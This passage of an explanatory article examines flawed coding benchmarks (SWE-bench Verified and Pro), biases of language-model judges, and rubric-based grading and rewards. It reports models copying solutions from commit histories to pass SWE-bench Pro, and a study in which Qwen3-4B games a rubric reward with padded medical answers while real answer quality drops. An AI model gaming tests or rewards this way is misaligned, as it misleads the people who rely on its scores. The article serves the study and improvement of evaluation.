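The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, which o3 kept failing and which were therefore more likely than the rest to have faulty tests. The 82 faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark. The true share could be higher, because the tests for the other 362 problems accepted o3's solutions but may reject other valid ones.

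OpenAI's example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool for checking Python code. The issue is a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers declare for their variables. The developer who resolved it wrote a helper function named `get_annotation`, and the test file imports that function by name, although the name doesn't appear in the issue. A patch that draws correct diagrams but uses a different name for the helper will fail with an import error before any test checks a diagram.

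The example of wide tests comes from sympy, a mathematics library. Its function `nthroot_mod` finds numbers whose *n*th power leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *p*. The reported bug is that the function misses the answer 0 when *a* is divisible by *p*. But the original developers fixed this bug and two other issues at once, including support for values of *p* that aren't prime, and their tests cover all three. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the reported bug but failed the tests for the other two issues.

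### How memory helps with a narrow test

A model can pass such tests if it has seen the original fix. The projects in SWE-bench are public, so their code and release notes are probably in pretraining data. Suppose one competent engineer in twenty would name the pylint helper `get_annotation`. A model working only from the issue would pass about 5% of the time, even if every patch it wrote worked. A model that remembered the name would pass nearly every time, even if it understood the bug no better.

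OpenAI saw signs of this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the auditors considered almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only` that the description doesn't clearly specify. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem, trying different prompts over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact wording from the description for at least some problems. The tests didn't cause this leak, but they made it more useful, because a model that recalled an arbitrary name from the original fix could pass tests that rejected other working patches. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended that other developers do the same.

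### Errors in both directions

Two later studies looked at the whole benchmark. Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, had two language models read each issue and its tests and decide whether every reasonable correct fix would pass. Both models answered no for 117 of the 500 problems, or 23%. In one of these, the only requested change is that a date-selection widget stop crashing when someone enters a huge year, but the test requires the widget to return the exact text "0-0-0."

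To check these verdicts, Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the tests in question, then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the issue, and 61% passed. Because looser tests also let more wrong patches through, the researchers then forced the model to loosen tests that neither reader had objected to, and 29% of failed patches passed. If every newly passing patch were correct, each of the 30 best public submissions would gain between 33 and 60 solved problems, but the researchers treat that as an upper limit.

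Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, looked for false acceptances instead. They had a language model write tests for parts of the code that the existing tests had missed. It then wrote plausible but wrong patches, and added tests to catch any that still passed. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems that had passed the original tests. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place.

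That is probably a high estimate. When the researchers inspected the new tests, they found that those for 53 of the 500 problems required details of the original fix, and they had to correct them. Leaving out those problems reduces the rejections to 1,683, or about 15% of the patches. One of their main examples is also debatable. It is a Django issue requesting a change in how the software passes a password to a database program. The new test uses a password that isn't text, and 25 patches fail because they don't convert it, but Yu and colleagues don't mention such passwords in their summary of the issue. In an earlier analysis cited in *Dissecting the SWE-Bench Leaderboards* (2025), the estimated average inflation of scores was 6.2 percentage points, compared with 14.6 in SWE-ABS.

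A false rejection on one problem and a false acceptance on another may leave a system's total unchanged, but the system still gets credit for the wrong patch. In both studies, correcting one kind of error changed the rank of nearly every system in the top 30.

### SWE-bench Pro and what came after it

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as the replacement. Its 731 public problems involve larger changes, and their descriptions include a list of requirements. A day later, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported flaws in a random sample of 100 problems. Many tests were too lenient. For example, one task was to let people register with an invitation and no email address, but its tests supplied an email address. Another task's tests would fail a correct program because they expected the wrong answers produced by a bug in the original code, which treated the condition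 "is not one of" as "is one of."

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation in July 2026. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the public problems are broken. AI agents working with a researcher counted 200 broken problems, and a panel of engineers counted 249. The faults included overly strict tests, missing requirements, misleading descriptions and tests that incomplete solutions could pass. The 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, so the comparable figure for SWE-bench Verified is 16%, not 59.4%.

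The best models had already reached 80.3% on SWE-bench Pro. If only about 70% of the problems are sound, they must have passed some of the broken ones, whether through weak tests, lucky guesses or memory. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past code changes.

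How a benchmark's makers write its descriptions greatly affects how fair its tests are. In *What the Specification Did Not Say*, Ding (2026) checked five benchmarks for tests that depend on information missing from the description. In one benchmark, units of code whose tests depended on an unstated name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar units without this problem. In the other four, a third or more of the tasks had missing information when the descriptions were release notes or summaries by language models. Almost none did when the makers had screened the tasks or written them to match the tests. Removing the affected tests did not substantially change the ranking of the systems, so a flawed benchmark may still rank them reasonably well.

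One fix is to add the missing details to the description. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a new benchmark, rewrote 22.7% of its descriptions after a review. This makes the tests fairer, but it also tells the model some of the design decisions that an engineer would normally have to make. Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* keeps the descriptions short and changes the tests instead. An AI agent follows experts' instructions to write tests that fit each submitted solution, so a different function name need not cause a failure. However, the grader is then partly a language model, which can make mistakes.

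Ganhotra (2026) argues in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that no leaderboard deserves trust without an audit trail. The audit trail should include the hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked solutions, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the problems.

### What passing leaves out

Even perfect tests would grade only what a program does when it runs. They don't measure whether another programmer could read it, whether it repeats code the project already has, or whether it will be easy to change later. The same function gets the same mark whether its variables have clear names or names like `x1` and `x2`.

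Some requirements can't be tested directly. In *Building to the Test* (2026), researchers asked coding agents to rebuild a data table as a library of reusable components. The 222 tests had to run on a demonstration page, since a library does nothing visible until another program uses it. An agent could therefore pass by building a working page, even if nobody could reuse its components.

Projects also have rules about how contributors should write code. *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026) uses 823 checks to test whether agents follow them. *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, grades whether a patch is good enough for a project to accept. A patch gets zero if it fails an essential criterion, and otherwise gets a weighted score that covers design as well as correctness. Claude Opus 5.5 led with 45.5%, ahead of GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%.

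Tests also do little to distinguish between correct methods. The `max` version of the largest-number function checks each item once, while the sorting version does extra work to order the whole list. On a short list, both finish instantly and pass. Contest organizers can rule out slow methods by combining large inputs with strict time limits, but any method that is fast enough gets full marks. Unless the reward also favors using different methods, training on test results can therefore leave a model with one method where it used to have several, without lowering its test scores.

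## Language-model judges, with and without a reference answer

Developers can't test a summary, a legal essay or a piece of advice by running it, as they can a program. To grade such texts cheaply, they often have a second language model, called a judge, read them. In principle, a judge can recognize a valid output that shares almost no words with a reference text. A judge that has read the news item should easily recognize that Output B, the sentence about free ferries that scored zero on BLEU, is valid.

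### The prompt and the verdict

A judge's prompt usually contains the original request, an output, instructions for grading it and the required form of the verdict. *No Free Labels* (2025) describes two basic formats. In single grading, the judge receives one output and scores it or marks it right or wrong. In pairwise grading, it receives two outputs and picks the better one. Developers can add other material to either format, such as the article behind a summary, a list of criteria or a reference answer. A judge that is not given a reference answer is called reference-free.

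*SENECA* (2026), a paper on estimating the variety of a model's answers from a few samples, uses a typical prompt for judging against a reference answer. The prompt tells the judge to rate from 0 to 100 how consistent an answer is with the reference, gives one example about the capital of France, and requests only the rating. The researchers count a rating above 70 as correct, a cutoff they took from earlier work. If a question has several references, they keep the highest rating, as ROUGE does.

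Grading longer answers takes more care. *GPBam* (2026), a benchmark of German public law exams, gives each judge the case, its reference solution and the essay. Three judges from different developers score every essay, and the median score is the grade. The judges also score three control answers for each case: the reference solution, the reference solution to a different case, and a text that only repeats the facts. If a judge gives either of the last two a good mark, it is probably rewarding prose that sounds legal.

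Evaluators rank models from single grades by averaging each model's scores. With pairwise verdicts, they usually compute a win rate, which depends on how they treat ties. If a model wins 50 comparisons, ties 20 and loses 30, its win rate is 60% when a tie counts as half a win, 62.5% when the evaluator drops ties, and 50% when only wins count.

Pairwise grading also takes many comparisons. Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 per prompt. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* that a judge's choices can also be circular. It may prefer the first output to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first.

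### Order, length and familiar text

A pairwise judge may favor an output because it comes first or because it comes second. Evaluators can detect this by asking twice, with the order reversed the second time. They can count a win only if the same output wins both times, and record a tie if the verdict changes.

Repeating a comparison with the outputs in the same order doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always chose the first output would give the same verdict each time. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers, including the leading models of April 2026, across about 541,000 judgments. Two judges already in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95, which means they nearly always repeated their verdicts, but both also had a position bias above 0.10, which the paper classes as severe.

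The bias toward longer answers was small, below 0.011 for every judge. Norman and colleagues measured it with only one set of pairwise instructions, so other prompts might produce a larger bias. Users in the *BLEUBERI* data also tended to choose the longer answer, so some preference for length would match human preferences.

Judges may also favor their own writing. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), a study of an AI dental hygiene coach, cites research showing that they recognize and prefer it. Later work linked the preference to how familiar the text is to the judge, not only to which model family wrote it. If familiarity matters, a conventional answer has an advantage over an equally good but unusual one, whoever wrote them.

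Developers often vouch for a judge by reporting how often it agrees with people, but raw agreement can be misleading. Suppose a judge and a person each call 80% of outputs good. Even if they were labeling at random, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68%, of the outputs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by measuring how much of the possible improvement over chance the judge achieves:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

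If the two actually agree on 80% of outputs, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.375. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations, Norman and colleagues found that kappa was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement. A judge's rank among the 21 also moved by up to 14 positions between benchmarks, so a judge that does well on one kind of task may do poorly on another.

### Scores that bunch near the top

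Single grading avoids order effects but has other problems. Girrbach and colleagues took 5,000 prompts from a preference dataset, each with a preferred and a rejected answer, and had 12 open models grade the answers without references. Three of the models were trained specifically as judges. Each judge scored every answer ten times, using ordinary random sampling.

Even the most consistent judges gave their most common score only 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent did so 40% to 50% of the time. Judges also gave nearly every answer a high score when they had nothing to compare it with. On a scale of 1 to 10, preferred answers often averaged above 8, and some of the best judges gave even the rejected answers an average between 7 and 8.

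Because scores cluster in a narrow band, many pairs tie. The table shows how often three of the judges scored the preferred answer higher, the same or lower. The preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people.

| Judge | Scale | Preferred answer higher | Tie | Preferred answer lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 1–5 | 50.1% | 42.5% | 7.4% |
| Llama 70B | 1–10 | 61.2% | 27.1% | 11.7% |
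| Selene 70B, trained as a judge | 1–5 | 50.0% | 43.8% | 6.2% |
| Selene 70B, trained as a judge | 1–10 | 56.4% | 34.0% | 9.6% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–5 | 16.9% | 69.0% | 14.1% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 1–10 | 34.3% | 33.8% | 31.9% |

A finer scale reduces ties, but it doesn't always add information. With Llama as the judge, most of the ties that disappeared on the 10-point scale became correct orderings. With InternLM, about half became correct and half became wrong, as would be expected from random guessing.

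The way evaluators break ties can hide how often a judge fails to choose between two answers. Suppose a judge orders 40% of pairs correctly and 10% incorrectly, and ties on the other 50%. Breaking the ties at random adds 25 points, raising the judge's reported accuracy to 65%.

Girrbach and colleagues get more information from the same judge by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one, instead of sampling a single score. If a judge gives an answer a 7 with probability 0.3, an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 9 with probability 0.1, the weighted score is 7 × 0.3 + 8 × 0.6 + 9 × 0.1 = 7.8. Another answer with probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 gets 8.2. The most likely score for both answers is 8, but their weighted scores differ. Weighted scores also don't change from run to run, and they improved average accuracy on pairwise benchmarks by up to 5 percentage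 points. The method needs a judge whose probabilities are accessible and whose first token is the score. One of the specialized judges failed because it didn't follow that format.

### When both answers are good

A tie can be the correct verdict. Outputs A and B, about the closure of Mill Bridge and the free ferries, are both acceptable summaries. A pairwise judge that can't declare a tie must still choose one, so it will choose on some basis other than validity.

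Reversing the order of the answers will show whether order decides the judge's choice. But suppose the judge slightly prefers news about closures and picks A in 90 of 100 comparisons, whichever answer comes first. A model that always writes A will then have a 90% win rate against a model that always writes B, which looks like a large difference in quality. If the judge were told to call a tie when both answers are acceptable, the same comparisons might produce 100 ties. A forced choice counts a slight preference as much as a strong one because it records only which answer the judge prefers.

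Single grading has a version of this problem when more than one rating is defensible. If the judge must answer yes or no to "Does this summary report the main news?", the answer for B depends on whether "main" means the event itself or what matters most to travelers. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when evaluators check judges against human ratings of this kind.

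Guerdan and colleagues distinguish a forced choice, in which a rater picks one option, from a response set, which contains every rating the rater considers reasonable. For example, suppose 100 people rate the same output. If 50 think only "yes" is reasonable and 50 think only "no" is, their forced choices split 50 to 50. If all 100 think both answers are reasonable and choose at random, their forced choices also split about 50 to 50, even though they all agree. Guerdan and colleagues proved that forced choices can reveal the underlying response sets only if there is an option for every combination of reasonable answers, such as a "maybe" that raters must use when they consider both "yes" and "no" reasonable.

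This matters when developers choose a judge. Guerdan and colleagues compared nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including toxicity, relevance and factual consistency. They picked the judge that agreed best with people's forced choices, then measured how well its decisions matched those implied by people's response sets. Judges selected this way performed as much as 31% worse than judges selected using response sets. On toxicity, the best judge by response sets ranked second from last by forced choices.

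The human response sets in these experiments were partly hypothetical. The datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would also have accepted the other rating, and they tried a range of values based on the models' own behavior. The experiments therefore show how badly the usual check can go wrong, but not how often it does. Collecting both forced choices and response sets for about 100 items was enough to correct most of the error.

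Experts can also firmly disagree. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam essay that three human examiners scored at 1, 7 and 8. The examiner who gave it a 1 objected that it left out the decisive section of the law. The model judges' comments mentioned the same omission, but their scores were 5.5, 5.5 and 6. Those scores are close to the human average of 5.3, so the judges would look accurate in a comparison of averages, even though no examiner gave the essay a middling mark.

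A panel of judges helps only to the extent that its members make different mistakes, and agreement among them does not show that they are right. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), the median verdict of three language models never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it trailed by 12.8 percentage points. This comparison favors the single judge, because the researchers identified it from the same results. But the models did share errors. On 92 items from a health benchmark that a fourth judge had graded wrongly, the three models gave the same wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with an expected 27.5%. By contrast, *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* cites a study in which a panel of small judges from different model families tracked human ratings more closely than one large judge.

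### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested how well judges pick the better of two proposals for AI safety research, a task on which experts often disagree. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four experienced researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores.

Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of the other pair only 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for revised preferences that the researcher held with strong confidence. Some early disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal.

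For the benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs with a confident preference and scores at least two points apart. This left 92 pairs, with an estimated human agreement of 77%. The filter removes most pairs of about equal merit. The benchmark therefore avoids most of the forced-choice problem, but it doesn't show how judges handle close calls.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest, matching the researchers' preferences 60% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the 50% expected from guessing, although both were among the strongest models on general tasks. Fable 5 reached 69% on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. When both proposals answered the same question, models seemed to give too much weight to how directly each one answered it. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of guessing. Each score has a margin of error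 of about ten percentage points either way, so 92 pairs are too few to show reliably which model judges best.

*Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice* (2026) doesn't assume that one choice is right. In each of its 80 comparisons, drawn from 19 machine-learning papers, the model must choose which direction the research should take next. The researchers control for the order of the options and sort the choices into three groups. Some match the authors' choice, some consistently differ from it and may reflect a reasonable preference, and some are unstable and so show no real preference.

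### A reference beside a news article

In the *MORQA* medical study, language-model judges given doctors' answers tracked expert ratings better than word-overlap scores did. That comparison didn't isolate the effect of the references, so it doesn't show whether they made the judges more accurate.

In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) isolated the effect of the material a judge sees by varying only that material and keeping the judge and its instructions the same on seven public datasets. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a system given three retrieved passages answered that they didn't give the cost. A judge that saw only this answer found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price per square foot.

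A more capable judge didn't make up for the missing documents. The researchers tested three judges, whose prices differed by a factor of at least ten, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone. Guessing gives 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them.

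Kumar and colleagues tested the use of references on 310 news summaries in which people had marked each sentence as faithful to the article or not. A human-written summary of each article served as the reference. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the sentences under four conditions.

| Material shown with the summary | Correct sentences flagged as errors | Precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 0.544 | 0.565 |
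| Reference only | 85% | 0.535 | 0.552 |
| Article only | 31% | 0.739 | 0.769 |
| Article and reference | 70% | 0.579 | 0.618 |

The judge did no better with the reference alone than with neither the reference nor the article. Showing it the article raised precision, the share of flagged sentences that really contained errors, by 0.195. Adding the reference to the article then lowered precision by 0.160, which erased 82% of the gain. The judge found slightly more of the errors, but it went back to rejecting most of the correct sentences.

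The likely reason is that a reference shows one acceptable selection of the news. If the reference for the Mill Bridge item is identical to output A, it doesn't mention ferries, so a judge that compares B with it will find no support for free ferry rides, although the article would supply it. A judge given both texts may still rely on the reference, because checking one short summary against another is easier than searching an article. That is the researchers' interpretation. They measured only that the judge with both texts behaved much more like the one with the reference alone.

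The result held up when the researchers repeated the two reference conditions twice, but it comes from one dataset and one judge. A language model also decided which of the judge's complaints matched the errors people had marked. All three authors work at the company Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions before the relevant runs. Of the 81 they tested, only 32 met their stated thresholds and 50 went in the predicted direction. Both predictions about news references held, although outsiders can't yet check the private record of when the authors made them. Most of the numerical predictions from the paper's theory failed, so the measurements deserve more confidence than the theory.

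One way around the problem is to fit the reference to the output. In RevisEval, a 2025 method from Zhang, Wang and colleagues, a language model revises the output being evaluated, and the revised version becomes the reference. A revision of B would still be about ferries, so the judge would have no reason to penalize the choice of subject. But if the reviser misses an error, such as the wrong month in output C, the reference will contain it too.

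### Questions with one right answer

A reference answer can mislead a judge of summaries, but it can be very useful when a question has only one correct answer. In an exploratory test on factual questions, Kumar and colleagues found that the judge's balanced accuracy was 0.645 with the question and answer alone, 0.852 with a passage containing the relevant facts, and 0.919 with the reference answer. Adding the reference to the passage raised balanced accuracy by 0.051. Part of the reference's advantage arises because a correct answer repeats it and is therefore easy to pass. Detecting wrong answers is a fairer test, and the judge did only slightly better on it with the reference (88.2%) than with the passage (85.0%).

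A reference answer helps more when the judge can't work out the answer itself. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) used questions about perovskite solar cells whose answers are statistics computed from data. With the computed answer in its prompt, Claude Opus graded 99.4% of 4,530 outputs correctly, accepting 0.1% of the wrong answers and rejecting 2.3% of the correct ones. Without the computed answer, it rejected 30.7% of the correct ones because it had no way to verify them.

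Other judges are too lenient. Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages and found that they tended to accept wrong answers when they had no reference. Adding a reference reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in some settings, and the changes generally agreed with a sample of human judgments. A judge without a reference can therefore be too strict or too lenient, and Kranti and Vajjala recommend that developers first grade a sample with references to find out which.

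Even for factual questions, a reference may not list every right answer. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), a judge with references made 71 errors on 624 answers, wrongly rejecting 66 and wrongly accepting 5. Most of the false rejections happened because the references were incomplete. The paper also includes 26 correct answers that reference-based labels had marked wrong. On a scale from 0 to 1, judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores between 0.29 and 0.34, while judges that saw retrieved facts instead gave averages between 0.65 and 0.78. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

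A judge may also disregard the reference. Kumar and colleagues saw a hint of this when they showed a judge the question but no supporting facts. The judge flagged 54% of the correct answers, compared with 20% when it saw the answer without the question. They suggest that the judge formed its own belief about the answer from the question and used that as a reference, but the two prompts also differed in wording.

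*Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested the conflict by replacing the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones, for example by substituting another goalkeeper for Gianluigi Buffon. The judge had to decide whether an answer matched the reference, so an answer naming the substitute should have passed. On science questions with randomly chosen substitutes, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%, about what it would have scored by rejecting everything. The judges often marked answers wrong that plainly matched the reference. When the substitute was an answer the judge already treated as correct, accuracy hardly changed.

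Ignoring a reference could help when the reference is wrong, but it does harm when the reference is newer than the judge's training data. More detailed instructions, worked examples and step-by-step reasoning prompts didn't solve the problem. Larger models weren't consistently better, but the conflict affected some judges much less than others. On the same science questions, a version of Qwen3-30B without built-in reasoning dropped from 98.6% to 49.3%, while the reasoning version dropped from 99.0% to 85.2%. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points.

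## Scoring against a list of criteria

A grader can check an output for properties that valid answers share, instead of comparing it with examples of valid answers. Outputs A and B, the summaries about the closure of Mill Bridge and the free ferries, both mention the repairs and contain no false statements. A grader that checked for those two properties would pass both and reject output C, which gives the wrong month.

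### The Pyramid method

Two summaries with different content can be equally good, and Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, in *The Pyramid Method*, asked how a score could reflect that. Nenkova and Passonneau had introduced the method in 2004. It works as follows:

1. Several people summarize the same text.
2. An annotator splits their summaries into content units. Each unit is one fact, however the writers worded it.
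3. Each unit's weight is the number of summaries that contain it.
4. To grade a new summary, the annotator adds up the weights of its units and divides by the highest total that a summary with that many units could earn.

Suppose four editors summarize the Mill Bridge item, two like A and two like B. All four mention the repairs, so that fact has a weight of 4. The closure, the council's decision, the March date and the free ferries each appear in two summaries, so each has a weight of 2.

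- Output A contains the repairs, the closure, the decision and the date. It earns 4 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 10, the most that four facts can earn, so it scores 1.
- Output B contains the repairs and the ferries. It earns 4 + 2 = 6, the most that two facts can earn, so it also scores 1.
- Output C earns nothing for its wrong date, which matches no unit. It gets 8 out of 10, or 0.8.

B scored only 0.21 on ROUGE-1, so this is a big improvement. But it depends on the editors splitting evenly. If three had written like A and only one like B, the ferries would have a weight of 1 and the other facts about the closure a weight of 3. B would score 5/7, or 0.71, and C would score 10/13, or 0.77. The false summary would beat the valid one, partly because the weights favor the facts that most editors chose and partly because a false statement lowers the score no more than an irrelevant one.

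### From a rubric to a score

A rubric is a written list of criteria, often composed for a single prompt. Its author can set the weights directly and add penalties. A rubric for the Mill Bridge item might be:

- Says that Mill Bridge is being repaired: 3 points
- Gives at least one consequence for travelers: 2 points
- States something that the article contradicts: −5 points

The usual score is the sum of the points for every criterion the output meets, divided by the total of the positive points. Negative scores count as zero. A and B both get 5/5, and C gets (3 + 2 − 5)/5 = 0.

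Experts write some rubrics and language models write others. To apply a rubric, developers typically show a judge the prompt, the output and one criterion, and ask whether the output meets it. They repeat this for each criterion, and a program adds up the points. Alternatively, the judge reads the whole list and gives a single score.

Checking one criterion is easier than grading a whole answer, but judges still make mistakes. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) cites a breakdown of cases where judges wrongly marked a criterion as met. In 36.0% of these cases, the output satisfied only some of the requirements in a multi-part criterion. In another 34.6%, the judge gave credit for a claim that the output only implied.

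How the criteria divide the points also affects the score. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) studied HealthBench Professional, which has 525 medical conversations and 1,135 criteria written by physicians. Some criteria require "at least one of" several things, and others require all of them. Dixit and Hosseini split such criteria into separate items with equal shares of the points and regraded the same answers. Splitting the "at least one" criteria lowered scores by 8 to 16 percentage points on the affected conversations, while splitting the "all" criteria raised them by 19. The ranking of six models didn't change.

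Dixit and Hosseini recommend writing separate items, though they acknowledge that "at least one" may be exactly what an author meant. When a prompt has many valid answers, separate items can take points from good ones. If the Mill Bridge rubric had one point for the closure and one for the ferries instead of "at least one consequence", A and B would both drop to 4/5, although both are still good summaries.

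### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench, the best-known benchmark of this kind, in 2025. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it has 5,000 health conversations and was developed with 262 physicians across 60 countries. The physicians wrote roughly 48,000 criteria.

OpenAI checked its grading model by having physicians judge whether answers met certain criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analyzed the resulting 60,896 judgments. The grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709. Macro F1 is the average of two F1 scores, one for finding the criteria that an answer met and one for finding those it didn't. Physicians marked about 77% of criteria as met, so a grader that marked every criterion as met would be right about 77% of the time but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

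Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between GPT-4.1 and physicians and among physicians themselves. Physicians split on 22.5% of the cases. The odds of a split more than doubled when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, but real medical uncertainty had no such effect. The comparison covers only 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, and excludes the thousands that were each written for a single conversation.

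The more recent *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, reports F1 scores of 0.667 to 0.674 for model graders on 52 of the English cases, slightly below the 0.728 between physicians. Total scores are also uncertain. When two physicians checked the same Japanese answers against the same criteria, their totals differed by an average of 0.235, where full marks are 1.

LiveMedBench (2026) is a benchmark of 2,756 cases, each with its own checklist, for a total of 16,702 criteria. It used a language model to generate the criteria from reference answers instead of having physicians write them.

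Graders agree most where a rubric is explicit. In the Thai bar exam study, *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, three examiners and 26 models scored 15 answers using the same official regulation. All 29 gave similar scores to ten of the answers. The other five were answers to the question that had drawn scores of 1, 7 and 8. For that question, the regulation has no rule for grading a correct conclusion that omits the decisive section of the law. None of the 26 models reproduced the strict examiner's reading, so a developer who relied on them would not learn of it.

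### Rubrics as training rewards

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning, using rubric scores from GPT-4o-mini as the reward. In one experiment, they trained on about 3,500 HealthBench prompts with different rewards and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge rates the answer from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
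| Judge rates it against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written by a model without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written by a model from a reference answer | 35.9% |

In separate runs on about 20,000 medical prompts and as many science prompts, the best rubric method beat the plain 1-to-10 rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. These are relative gains, not percentage points. HealthBench, unlike GPQA-Diamond, also uses rubrics, so its gain partly reflects getting better at satisfying rubrics.

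Adding up points can rank an answer that fails an essential criterion above one that meets them all, a weakness these scores can't show. One rubric asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severely acidic blood in the first four hours. Under the training weights, its two essential criteria are worth 1.0 each, three important ones 0.7 each, an optional one 0.3, and one on the danger of overcorrection 0.9, for a total of 5.3. An answer that gets everything right except the dose scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer with the right dose that skips the step-by-step arithmetic, the optional remark and the warning scores 3.4/5.3, or 0.64.

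*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows a model learning to exploit this. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics with the usual weighted sum. They then graded it on HealthBench's criteria for each conversation and on a held-out set of physician-written criteria about whether the answer makes the right decision for the user.

| Qwen3-4B | Criteria for each conversation | Held-out physician criteria |
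|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on the sum of the criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on one overall score for the same list | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Trained on grouped criteria (ProRubric) | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The score that most papers report rose while the held-out score fell by more than half. When told "My baby has a fever," the model trained on the sum wrote 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria, one of which requires that the referral not be buried in text. In tests that edited the untrained model's answers, naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9.

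The proposed remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and avoids a stated failure, such as delaying urgent care. This raised the average over seven benchmarks from 45.6 to 46.9, compared with 39.2 before training. On the held-out criteria, though, the model was still far worse than before training, and asking the judge for one overall score did equally well. Fine-tuning on example answers from the same dataset raised the held-out score to 66.3, higher than any of the rewards did.

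A language model, not clinicians, graded the answers against both sets of criteria. But two judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, one in about 66% of comparisons and the other in about 94%. On writing tasks, by contrast, the held-out score rose by 16 points with the ordinary sum, and the researchers don't know why.

### Valid answers that a rubric rejects

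If the Mill Bridge rubric had been written with only output A in mind, its second criterion might have been "Says when the bridge will reopen." B would then score 3/5. The rubric on acidic blood seems to have been written this way. Its reference answer suggests about 150 units of bicarbonate, and an essential criterion requires that figure. If another doctor would safely start with a different amount, an answer giving that amount loses as many points as one giving a dangerous dose.

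*Rubricon* (2026), a system for writing rubrics, uses a model to compare outputs with an expert's answer and turn any shortcomings into criteria. These new criteria tended to treat the expert's particular choices as requirements.

Gunjal and colleagues, however, got better results with reference answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), which used 24 questions from Taiwanese national exams, found that removing the criteria but keeping the official answers made no measurable difference to the grading, while removing both made it unreliable and inflated the scores.

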